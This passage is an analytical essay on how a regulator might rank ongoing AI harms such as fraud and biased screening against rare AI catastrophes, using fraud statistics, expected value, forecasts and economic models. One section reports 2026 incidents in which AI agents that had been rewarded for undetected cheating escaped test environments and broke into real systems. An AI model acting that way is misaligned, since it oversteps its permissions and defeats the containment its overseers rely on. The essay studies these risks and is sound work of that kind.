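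The main objection to Kasirzadeh's account is that societies repair damage as they go. Harms accumulate only if they arrive faster than people can deal with them. If courts receive 30,000 claims a year and can hear 35,000, no lasting backlog forms. If they can hear only 25,000, 50,000 claims are waiting after ten years, even though the harm behind each claim can be repaired. The account is strongest where AI damages the means of repair, such as courts, elections and a trusted press, and weaker where it leaves them intact. Nobody has shown how much erosion a modern state can take before it collapses, so a decade of calm would not be evidence for or against the account.

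*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over institutions without a collapse or a hostile AI. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they depended on people. Employers needed workers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, so people could withhold something these institutions needed. If AI systems take over most of this work, people lose that leverage. They may keep their votes for a while, but a government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to respond to voters.

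The changes in one area also make the others harder to resist. Companies that earn more by replacing workers can spend more on lobbying, and the rules they obtain speed up the replacement. Each step might look reversible, since an agency that automates its call center can hire people again next year. But after thousands of such steps, people who want to reverse them may no longer have the economic or political power to do it. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be a permanent loss of human influence, and perhaps extinction.

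Critics can reply that people would still own the machines and make the laws. If AI systems do what their owners ask, the owners could use them to spot the loss of control early and stop it. Oil states are a rough comparison, since their governments also get much of their income from something other than citizens' work. Many of them are authoritarian, as we would expect if the argument were right, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Kulveit and colleagues answer that any company or country that holds back will lose ground to its competitors. That explains why the drift might continue, but it doesn't show that the drift could never be reversed, which would have to be true for it to belong in the same class as extinction.

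Both arguments give a regulator reason to reconsider some harms it has called recoverable, though they don't make every scam an existential risk. Stealing $2,500 from a pensioner doesn't weaken the courts, but a system that lets officials monitor judges and reporters may remove the people who would have exposed its errors.

### The 300 households

Suppose the regulator values each of the 300 lasting losses at $1 million. Adding that $300 million to the $120 million in repairable losses brings the year's total to $420 million. If the regulator had labeled the whole category "recoverable", it would have hidden the lasting losses, which make up 71 percent of the total.

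That share depends heavily on the assumed $1 million per household. At $100,000, the lasting losses would be $30 million, or 20 percent of the total, and at $400,000 they would equal the repairable ones. Any such price is open to dispute, and paying it would not restore anyone's health, but leaving these losses out would value them at zero.

The clearest sign of error in a ranking of this kind is that it judges reversibility only for society as a whole. A loss of $420 million spread over 50 million people is $8.40 each, which the country will easily absorb. By that standard, hardly any ongoing harm is irreversible, and the catastrophe would hardly be irreversible either. It kills 500,000 people, but a country whose population normally grows by 1 percent a year would replace that number in about a year. Nobody would accept this as a reason to call the deaths recoverable. A regulator that counts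 the catastrophe's victims individually has to count the 300 households individually too.

Judging only the harm to individuals would also be a mistake, because it would miss the stolen election or a lasting loss of self-government. The regulator should record an answer at each level and list the 300 lasting losses separately from the $120 million, so that a reader who rejects the $1 million figure can still see those losses.

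The fraud figures need the same treatment, because they don't record how many of the 400,000 victims lost a home or fell ill as a result. Under Canada's rule for unknown answers, the regulator would choose the lowest score. Yet if just one victim in a thousand suffered a lasting loss, that would be 400 people a year, more than the 300 households the regulator already knows about.

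## Adding up harms that are small and frequent

The regulator has so far taken its $1 billion in yearly fraud losses as given. That figure is an estimate, and the judgments used to produce it can change it severalfold.

Suppose the regulator received 100,000 separate reports of fraud in which scammers used AI. A survey suggested that only one victim in five makes a report, which implies 500,000 victims. The regulator then judged that 80 percent of them would have kept their money if the scammers had not had AI, which leaves 400,000. At an average of $2,500 each, they lost $1 billion:

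total = reports × victims per report × share caused by AI × average loss

The two middle terms are the weakest. The same reports yield $250 million if AI made the difference in only 20 percent of cases, and $2 billion if only one victim in ten makes a report.

### What the official fraud figures count

If a scammer uses a chatbot to write an email he could have written himself, AI was involved but did not cause the victim's loss. Official figures so far record at most that AI was involved. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, gives a separate total for AI. The City of London Police, Britain's lead force for fraud, publishes a similar one.

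| | United States | England, Wales and Northern Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2025 | Financial year 2025–26 |
| Reports linked to AI | 22,364, out of 1,008,597 | 956 |
| Losses linked to AI | $893m, out of $20.9bn | £9.6m |
| Average loss per AI report | About $39,900 | About £10,000 |
| Test for AI | The complaint refers to AI | The victim identified AI as a factor |

Both tests depend on what victims noticed. Someone who bought shares in a fake AI company from an ordinary cold caller might be counted in the American total, while someone who never realized that his daughter's voice on the phone was a clone would not. The British count rose from 193 reports to 956 in a year, but some of the increase may have come from people learning to suspect AI. Britain also replaced its national reporting service partway through the second year.

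The share of investment scam losses attributed to AI may depend heavily on how each country records them. In the US, complaints that mention AI account for $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to such scams, or about 7 percent. The City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* puts all British investment fraud at £879.8 million. Even if all of the £9.6 million attributed to AI came from investment fraud, AI's share would be about 1 percent. A difference in how often scammers use AI probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

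The FBI takes the gap between $632 million and the total as proof that many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the gap would look the same if most investment scams used no AI. The growth of fraud is also weak evidence that scammers are using AI. Losses reported to the bureau rose by 26 percent in 2025, but they had risen by 64 percent in 2021 and 49 percent in 2022, when few scammers could have used a chatbot like ChatGPT.

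The American total also doesn't match its breakdown by type of crime. The FBI assigns each complaint to one type, so the AI complaints in the breakdown should add up to the total. They add up to only 13,496 complaints and $799 million, which is about 8,900 complaints and $95 million short. The notes to the tables don't explain the difference.

Unreported cases are a larger gap. According to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America estimates that the true cost of online crime is over seven times what victims reported to the FBI. Its figure for AI-enabled fraud, $6.3 billion, is also about seven times the FBI's. This scaling assumes that victims of AI scams report about as often as other victims, and it multiplies any errors in the original tagging of cases as AI-related.

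Britain has an estimate of all fraud but not of AI's part in it. The Home Office puts fraud against individuals at more than 4 million offenses in 2025, according to CoinGeek's *UK publishes fraud strategy to 2029, tackles crypto, AI risks*. If 1 percent of those offenses would not have happened without AI, that would be about 40,000 cases, and 10 percent would be about 400,000. Nobody can work out from the 956 reports which figure is closer.

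Some cases also appear in more than one total. About three quarters of the AI losses in the FBI's figures, $659 million, also involved cryptocurrency, so adding the bureau's AI and cryptocurrency totals would count that money twice. Totals from different agencies can overlap too. AARP, which represents older Americans, cites a separate Federal Trade Commission figure of $7.9 billion for investment scams in 2025. Some victims presumably complained to both agencies, so adding the two agencies' figures to get $16.5 billion would count those victims' losses twice.

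The worst errors come from counting all of a harm without estimating how much of it AI caused. The OECD's *AI-Enabled Scams Cause Surge in UK Financial Fraud Losses* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor that the organization labels as AI-generated and not its official view, attributes more than £576 million of British losses in 2025 to scammers' use of AI. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* gives £576.4 million as the total for all authorized push payment fraud, in which a scammer persuades the victim to make the transfer. UK Finance (2026), the banking trade body that produced the figures, says that criminals use AI to "industrialise operations", but that doesn't mean every such fraud involved AI. The total is 60 times the losses that victims linked to AI in their reports to the police. It also includes £354.3 million that banks and payment companies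 refunded.

When a total for AI fraud matches the total for all fraud of some kind, nobody has estimated AI's share.

### Why discrimination is harder to total

The formula's first term is unreliable for discrimination because few rejected applicants know enough to make a report. The average loss is just as hard to establish. Suppose a biased tool cuts the chance of an interview from 20 to 15 percent for 1,000 applicants. About fifty people lose an interview, but nobody can tell which fifty, and all 1,000 received worse treatment. Other applicants get those interviews, so everyone's combined wages might not fall. Fraud also moves money from one person to another, but nobody subtracts the thief's gain when adding up fraud losses.

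A count of errors also doesn't show how they are distributed. Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to ten employers, whose screening tools wrongly reject a fifth of the applications, or 2,000 in all. If the employers use ten different tools that err independently, the chance that all ten reject a given person is about one in 10 million. If they all use one tool, and it makes the same mistake about a person every time, all 2,000 errors fall on the same 200 people, who are rejected by every employer.

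Researchers can at least measure how much an AI system changes a decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to screen candidates for 16 occupations across 1,526 scenarios. Some scenarios included recommendations from a simulated AI system whose racial preferences the researchers had set. They controlled the quality of the résumés and used names and affinity groups to suggest that candidates were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian.

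People with no AI advice, or with advice that showed no racial preference, chose candidates from each group at equal rates. When the advice favored one group, people favored that group too, up to 90 percent of the time. This comparison isolates the effect of the advice, which neither fraud count does.

The study doesn't provide a national total, because the participants were not filling real jobs and the researchers chose how biased the system was. Estimating a total would also require knowing how many employers use biased tools, how biased each tool is and how many people applied. Without those figures, an agency may leave the total for discrimination blank. A spreadsheet adds a blank cell as zero, so discrimination then ranks last because nobody measured it. It would be better to enter a rough range with its assumptions, or the word "unknown" if whoever sets the priorities won't read it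 as "small".

### What incident databases leave out

Incident databases record harms that never reach the police, but they only partly fill the gap. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate each incident in the AI Incident Database on 13 types of harm, with five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". MIT warns that the scale misses diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as labor displacement, because it rates incidents individually.

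A lending model that wrongly refuses loans to thousands of people may appear in the database as one incident with a modest rating. Adding up the ratings wouldn't measure the total harm, because the amount of harm each level represents is unknown and "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type.

MIT says its model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. But submission is voluntary, and more accurate ratings couldn't recover events that nobody submitted. Few ordinary frauds seem to be recorded as incidents. The AI Incident Database has 283 cases of misuse, while the FBI received 22,364 AI complaints in a single year, although some incidents cover many victims.

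In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) tried to rank types of harm without needing precise amounts. They used 816 expert annotations of who suffered what kind of harm in incidents from the AIAAIC repository, another public collection. They then ranked nine groups by how severe they considered harm to each, with artists at the bottom, workers in the middle and the general public at the top.

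Each type of harm received a score between 0 and 1, based on the share of its annotations that fell on each group. The score equals the average rank of the groups harmed minus a half, all divided by nine. Political and economic harm scored highest at 0.85, which corresponds to an average rank of about 8. Physical harm scored 0.73, human rights harm 0.67 and financial harm 0.51, the lowest of the nine types.

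These scores reflect who suffers a harm more than how bad it is. A minor annoyance to the general public raises a score more than a worker's death does. The number of cases doesn't affect the score either, so a type of harm with ten cases scores the same as one with 10,000 if the same groups suffer it in the same proportions. Users and vulnerable groups suffered more human rights harms than any other group suffered of any one type, yet political harm and four other types scored higher than human rights.

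When Vei and colleagues swapped neighboring groups in their order up to five times, the ranking of harms hardly changed. But when they considered every possible order, the score for political and economic harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. They call their order illustrative and let users choose another, so whoever orders the groups can strongly influence which harm ranks first. The method may help an agency identify which harms affect the people it most wants to protect, but it can't supply the missing totals.

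### Choosing a unit

Some philosophers object to adding up different people's harms at all, but an agency that adds them up needs a common unit. Money is the most convenient, but a scammer can take $50,000 only from someone who has it, so an agency that prioritizes the largest losses will tend to protect wealthier victims first. Dollar losses also greatly understate some very serious harms. In 2025 the FBI recorded 214 complaints that involved both AI and crimes against children, with combined losses of $9,866.

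Healthy life years count a year in full health as one and a year of illness as a fraction. A year of life counts the same whether the person is rich or poor, but poor people often die younger, so preventing a death among them may save fewer years. The measure leaves out fraud that costs people their savings without making them ill, and it leaves out the loss of a fair hearing.

An agency could instead count rights violations, which would give poor and rich claimants the same weight. It would then have to decide how much worse some violations are than others. If it counted them all equally, 17 years of the invented regulator's wrong benefit decisions would total 510,000 violations and outweigh the catastrophe's 500,000 deaths.

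The regulator can also keep money as its unit and adjust for income, because losing a dollar usually matters more to a poorer person. A common method multiplies each loss by the ratio of average income to the victim's income, raised to a power *e*. The higher *e* is, the faster a dollar's importance falls as income rises. Suppose average income is $50,000, fraud victims earn the average, and the households with wrong benefit decisions live on $12,500.

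| | Unweighted loss | *e* = 1 | *e* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | $1bn | $1bn | $1bn |
| Wrong benefit decisions, repairable losses only | $120m | $480m | $1.92bn |

The households have a quarter of the average income, so each dollar they lose counts four times as much as a dollar lost at the average income when *e* is 1, and 16 times as much when *e* is 2. Fraud is the larger harm when *e* is 1, but the benefit decisions are larger when it is 2. Many economists' estimates of *e* fall between 1 and 2, and the order of these harms depends on which value is right, which economists haven't settled.

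Opponents of such weights argue that governments should help the poor through taxes and benefits and count every dollar equally elsewhere. This argument is weak here because the benefit system itself failed these households. However, the $1.92 billion is a weighted figure, not the amount households lost, so the regulator shouldn't compare it with a $1 billion severity threshold or the cost of a program, and should publish the unweighted $120 million beside it.

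## Ranking by expected value

The regulator now has a yearly total for each ongoing harm and has to compare it with a catastrophe that may never happen. The usual method is expected value, which multiplies the loss from each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. For a harm with only one possible outcome, the formula is:

expected annual loss = annual probability × loss if it happens

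Fraud occurs every year, so its probability is 1 and its expected loss is the full $1 billion. For the catastrophe, the regulator first needs a value for 500,000 lives. Government agencies use the "value of a statistical life", which economists estimate from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. This figure reflects how people value small reductions in risk, not what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death. At $10 million a life, the catastrophe would cost $5 trillion.

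| Annual chance | Average deaths a year | Expected annual loss | Compared with the ongoing harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | $50m | Less than either |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | $500m | Half of fraud, slightly more than wrong benefit decisions ($420m) |
| 1 in 5,000 | 100 | $1bn | Equal to fraud |
| 1 in 3,500 | 143 | $1.43bn | About equal to both together ($1.42bn) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | $5bn | 3.5 times both together |

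The break-even probability is the ongoing harm's yearly cost divided by the loss from the catastrophe. For fraud, $1 billion divided by $5 trillion is 1 in 5,000. To rank the catastrophe against fraud, the regulator only needs to know whether the catastrophe's probability is above or below that figure.

The other inputs are uncertain too. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* gives the US Department of Transportation's range of values for 2021 as about $7 million to $16.5 million a life. Across that range, the break-even point moves from 1 in 3,500 to 1 in 8,250. If fraud due to AI costs between $250 million and $2 billion, the break-even point lies between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,500. Both ranges are much narrower than the hundredfold gap between the advisers' probabilities, so the ranking depends mostly on which adviser is right.

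The rule treats 100 deaths every year as equal to 500,000 deaths once in 5,000 years. Many people would pay more to avoid the single event, partly because it could also wreck hospitals, courts and public order. The regulator can add those losses to the $5 trillion.

### What the probabilities rest on

Insurers estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers calculate an asteroid's path from physics. Nobody can do either for an AI catastrophe, because none has happened and we have no tested theory for predicting one. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, first published in 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue that the extinction probabilities people quote are too unreliable for governments to use. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises an expert forecasting panel. But they think a government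 that places burdens on people must be able to explain why, and it can't do that by citing a forecaster's hunch.

This is a good argument against treating the numbers as measurements, but the regulator still has to make a judgment. If it ranks by expected loss and puts fraud first, it has in effect decided that the catastrophe's probability is below 1 in 5,000, and it owes the public an explanation for that too.

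The best-known systematic attempt to produce such numbers is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and try to change each other's minds. Some were experts in a field such as AI or biology, and others were "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The superforecasters' median estimates were a 2.1 percent chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 0.38 percent chance that it would cause extinction. The AI experts' medians were about 12 percent and 3 percent.

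When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more badly. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and the experts 8.6 percent, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. This is weak evidence for the experts' higher estimates of danger, because someone can underestimate how fast AI improves without underestimating how dangerous it is. Across all subjects, the two groups were also about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had no significant correlation with their views on long-term risk.

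Discussion hasn't closed the gap either. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent. The two groups looked together for questions answerable by 2030 that would most change their minds, but neither side moved much. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz concludes that estimates vary so widely "because we are clueless", though she thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth.

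The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives more recent estimates, from a survey in May and June. It asked for the chance that AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. These are the experts' medians:

| By the end of | If AI progresses slowly | If AI progresses rapidly |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
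| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Spread evenly over the years to 2050, these forecasts come to about 1 in 2,400 a year with slow progress and 1 in 480 with rapid progress. Both are above the break-even point for fraud, and the event the panel forecast is worse than the regulator's catastrophe. If a tenth of the country's people died, the loss would be $50 trillion and the break-even point would fall to 1 in 50,000. A regulator that trusted this panel would therefore put the catastrophe first even if AI progressed slowly. Rapid progress would also increase fraud, but by less. The panel's median forecast for cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 is about 50% higher with rapid progress than with slow progress ($70 billion against $46 billion), while the chance of catastrophe by 2050 is five times as high.

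Some of the lower forecasts assume that governments will act. Some panelists wrote that they expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to adopt protective rules before a tenth of humanity died. A regulator therefore can't use their forecasts as a reason not to make those rules.

Some people think AI catastrophes are not rare. The same panel's median expert gave a 62 percent chance, and its median superforecaster a 70 percent chance, of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Those thresholds are far below 500,000 deaths, but Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports a survey of experts who saw a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. Given such estimates, calling the catastrophe "low-probability" assumes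 an answer to the disputed question of how likely it is.

Hubinger gave a reason for his estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade, but no calculation. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, he said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning how to keep such a system's behavior in line with human intentions. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that the figure is his personal view, not the company's, and that he rates the risk from current models as low. People in his position know better than outsiders how well safety methods work, but they are no better placed to predict how governments would respond or whether an AI that escaped control could kill 8 billion people.

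### Whether the 2026 incidents change the odds

The panel finished its forecasts before a series of incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, accessed computers without permission. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* reports that Anthropic disclosed three cases that month in which its Claude models escaped test environments run by other companies and broke into real systems. Anthropic said the testers had deliberately switched off the usual cybersecurity safeguards and that misconfigured environments had contributed.

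Breakthrough Journal attributes most of what happened to such details. In the Hugging Face case, training had rewarded undetected cheating, and OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and a poorly secured test environment. The magazine finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models that have reasonable safeguards. This is a fair reason not to treat the incidents as a preview of extinction. The incidents are less reassuring about containment, because OpenAI meant to keep its agents inside the test environment and failed.

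Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much the incidents could change an adviser's estimate. An adviser who thinks they were three times as likely to occur if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't should triple her odds of catastrophe. If she started at 1 in 100,000, she would move to about 1 in 33,000, still well below the break-even point for fraud. An adviser who started at 1 in 1,000 would move to about 3 in 1,000, so the two would still disagree by a factor of about 100. To raise the lower estimate to 1 in 5,000, the incidents would have to be about 20 times as likely if a catastrophe were coming, and failures under such unusual test conditions are probably weaker evidence than that.

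Breakthrough Journal also objects to judging AI safety by the risk of extinction. It cites a RAND Corporation study that found a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people but not everyone, because too few usable warheads exist. The regulator's catastrophe involves only half a million deaths, so evidence against extinction may have little bearing on how likely that catastrophe is.

### When one estimate hides a reversal

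Suppose the regulator gives equal weight to its two most extreme advisers, who put the probability of the catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The ordinary average of these probabilities is about 1 in 2,000, which makes the expected loss $2.5 billion and ranks the catastrophe first. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1 in 10,000, which makes the expected loss $500 million and ranks fraud first.

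If each adviser is equally likely to be right, the ordinary average is the correct one for expected value, but the highest estimate dominates it. If a third adviser joined with an estimate of 1 in 100, the average would jump to about 1 in 270 and the expected loss to $18 billion, so whoever chooses the advisers can determine the ranking. Forecasters often prefer medians or geometric means because extreme answers affect them less, but a regulator who used them would no longer be calculating an expected loss.

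A ranking by expected value is mistaken if it relies on a single estimate when other estimates its makers consider possible would reverse the order. "Catastrophe $2.5 billion, fraud $1 billion" would be such a ranking. The regulator would be more honest if it published the break-even point and said that anyone who ranks the catastrophe first must believe its annual chance is above 1 in 5,000. Critics could then dispute that belief directly.

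### The economic case for spending more

A government can also use expected value to decide whether to pay for protection. Shulman and Thornley assess global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people, with the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17 percent over the century, or 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. An American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

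They estimate that a set of protective measures would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. A catastrophe that kills 5 billion out of at most 9 billion people gives each American at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying.
2. A cut of 0.1 points therefore lowers each American's risk by about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 lives on average in a population of 330 million.
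3. At $7 million a life, the lowest official figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting it by 7 percent a year leaves $646 billion.

The measures pass the test by a wide margin. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction. They count only American lives and give no value to people who might be born later. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive.

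The 0.1-point reduction is their judgment, and it seems modest under their risk estimates because it removes only about a twentieth of the decade's risk. But if the true risk were a hundredth of what they assume, removing all of it would be worth about $120 billion, less than a third of the cost.

AI safety and governance account for only a small part of the itemized costs, up to $10 billion of about $320 billion, and protection against pandemics accounts for most of the rest. The pandemic measures can be justified without forecasting anything unprecedented, because pandemics as damaging as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century, whereas AI has no comparable record.

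In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) considers AI alone. He starts from COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average American's share of a year's GDP.

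In his model, society divides its income between consumption and safety, then faces a single risk of extinction at the end of the period. Spending *x* on safety leaves a risk of

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*x*)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α is how quickly spending removes that share. Because of the exponential term, each further dollar removes less risk than the one before. Jones's baseline assumes a 1 percent risk over ten years, half of it removable, and supposes that a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Society should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

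| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5m | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |
| Initial risk of 0.1% | 0 |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including initial risks between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in about 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, typically because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When he allowed initial risks of up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent.

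Jones chose the ranges for the random draws, so the draws don't settle the argument about probability. He made every risk between 0 and 2 percent equally likely, which leaves only a 5 percent chance that the true risk is below 0.1 percent, where a skeptic would put most of the probability. Nobody has measured how much spending can reduce extinction risk, and that matters as much to the result as the risk itself.

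The invented regulator's catastrophe would kill one resident in a hundred, so even the highest of the advisers' estimates gives each person only about a 0.01 percent chance of dying in it over ten years. That is a hundredth of Jones's baseline risk. If safety is as expensive as he assumes, the optimal spending in his model is zero, even though the catastrophe's expected loss is five times that of fraud. A cheap and effective safeguard would still be worth buying, but the regulator can identify one only by estimating what the next dollar would achieve.

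### When the worst case has no limit

The ranking so far assumes that the catastrophe has a fixed size. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman, writing about climate change, asked what happens when nobody knows how bad the worst outcome could be. The answer depends on how quickly larger losses become less likely in the tail of the distribution.

Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of losing $1 billion. In a thin-tailed case, a loss ten times as large is a hundred times less likely. The expected losses are $100 million, $10 million, $1 million and so on, which add up to about $111 million. In a fat-tailed case, a loss ten times as large is only ten times less likely. Each step then adds another $100 million, so the total has no limit.

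Ignorance can itself produce a fat tail, because with few observations of a system under extreme conditions, nobody can rule out that outcomes vary far more widely than expected. Weitzman combined such a tail with the assumption that losses become unboundedly bad as people approach having nothing, and found that society should then be willing to give up almost everything to reduce the danger. He called this the Dismal Theorem. Bailey's *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk* summarizes it as saying that some consequences would be so disastrous that cost-benefit analysis should not apply to them, however unlikely they are.

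William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, replied that the result holds only if societies are so averse to risk that they would spend unlimited amounts to avoid a tiny chance of ruin. Real societies don't behave this way. Governments, for example, spend only modest sums watching for asteroids. The infinity also disappears if the loss has a ceiling, as it does when each life has a finite value. Weitzman accepted this but pointed out that the answer then depends on where the analyst sets the ceiling, and there is little evidence to guide that choice.

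The largest possible loss for the regulator to consider is $500 trillion, or 50 million lives at $10 million each. Even with that limit, the less likely, deadlier outcomes can change the ranking. Suppose the chance of 500,000 deaths is 1 in 5,000, the chance of 5 million is 1 in 50,000, and the chance of all 50 million is 1 in 500,000. Each outcome has an expected loss of $1 billion, so the total is $3 billion. If the regulator considered only the first outcome, it would conclude that the catastrophe ties with fraud, when its expected loss is three times as large.

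### Counting people who do not yet exist

Extinction adds more to the expected loss than the deaths it causes. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing everyone would also prevent all future generations.

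Even if future people aren't counted, a small reduction in extinction risk can have a very large expected value. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) uses this reasoning to explain why he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He argues that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percent, they would save over eight million lives on average. He presents the 0.1 percent as an assumption and says he doesn't know how worried he ought to be.

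Counting future people makes even very small probabilities of catastrophe important. At present birth rates, about a trillion people would be born over the next 8,000 years. At $10 million each, their lives would be worth $10 quintillion. The annual probability at which the catastrophe's expected harm equals that of the invented country's fraud would then fall to 1 in 10 billion.

Not everyone accepts that sum. Many people think that never being born is not a loss to anyone, so extinction is terrible mainly for those it kills. Discounting also reduces the value of the distant future. At 3 percent a year, $10 million in 500 years is worth about $4 today. Philosophers mostly object to discounting lives, because at that rate one death today counts more than two million deaths 500 years from now.

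Shulman and Thornley argue that a government that gave full weight to future generations could justify enormous sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to build sealed underground colonies or pay researchers to abandon slightly dangerous technologies. They argue that voters would reject such a program, so the argument for future generations "overshoots" as a guide for democracies. They think a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

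### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Philosophers call this problem "fanaticism". If value has no upper limit, a large enough prize can outweigh any certain benefit, however small the chance of winning it. A regulator that accepted this would have to stop helping 400,000 fraud victims if someone described a big enough disaster and the regulator had a one-in-a-trillion chance to prevent it.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, show that the alternatives also have drawbacks. In their example, a dying person has a ticket that guarantees one more year of life. She can swap it for a ticket that offers ten times as many years but multiplies her chance of getting them by 0.999, and she can repeat the swap as often as she likes. Each swap looks sensible, but after 10,000 of them she has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of an unimaginably long life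 and will otherwise die at once.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory has one of three implications. The first is that every swap is worth making, which they call reckless. The second is that at least one swap is not worth making because no gain, however large, would make up for a tiny drop in probability at that point, which they call timid. The third is that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, so the options cannot be put in a consistent order.

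Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), accepts the reckless conclusion because he thinks the alternatives are worse. Some of them make a good decision depend on things it can't affect, which is strange. For example, if extra value counts for less when the world already contains a lot, someone choosing between two charities might first have to find out how happy people were in an ancient civilization.

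A simple alternative is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff. With a cutoff of 1 in 50,000 a year, the regulator would ignore a risk of 1 in 100,000. But if ten separate AI systems each posed that risk, it would ignore all ten, even though their combined risk of about 1 in 10,000 would be above the cutoff. Anyone could therefore remove a danger from the ranking by dividing it into small enough parts.

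The objection about fanaticism applies to arguments that need trillions of future people to make up for a probability close to zero. The advisers' estimates are not that extreme. An American's annual chance of dying on the road is about 1 in 8,000, and few people consider that too small to justify seat belts. The objection therefore gives the regulator little reason to dismiss a 1 in 1,000 chance of 500,000 deaths.

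### Whether the future is worth as much as it seems

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that even the expected value of preventing extinction is much lower than its defenders claim. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he points out that humanity has to survive every later century as well as this one. Suppose the chance of extinction is 20 percent in every century and each century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*. The expected value of the future is then

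0.8*v* + 0.8²*v* + 0.8³*v* + … = 4*v*

Removing all of this century's risk while leaving later risks unchanged would raise the total by *v*, the value of one century, to 5*v*. The gain would be the same at a risk of 1 percent per century, where the total would rise from 99*v* to 100*v*. One century's value is a great deal, but it is far less than the value of the millions of years in the usual calculation. Pessimism about later centuries shortens the expected future, so it doesn't strengthen the case for protecting it.

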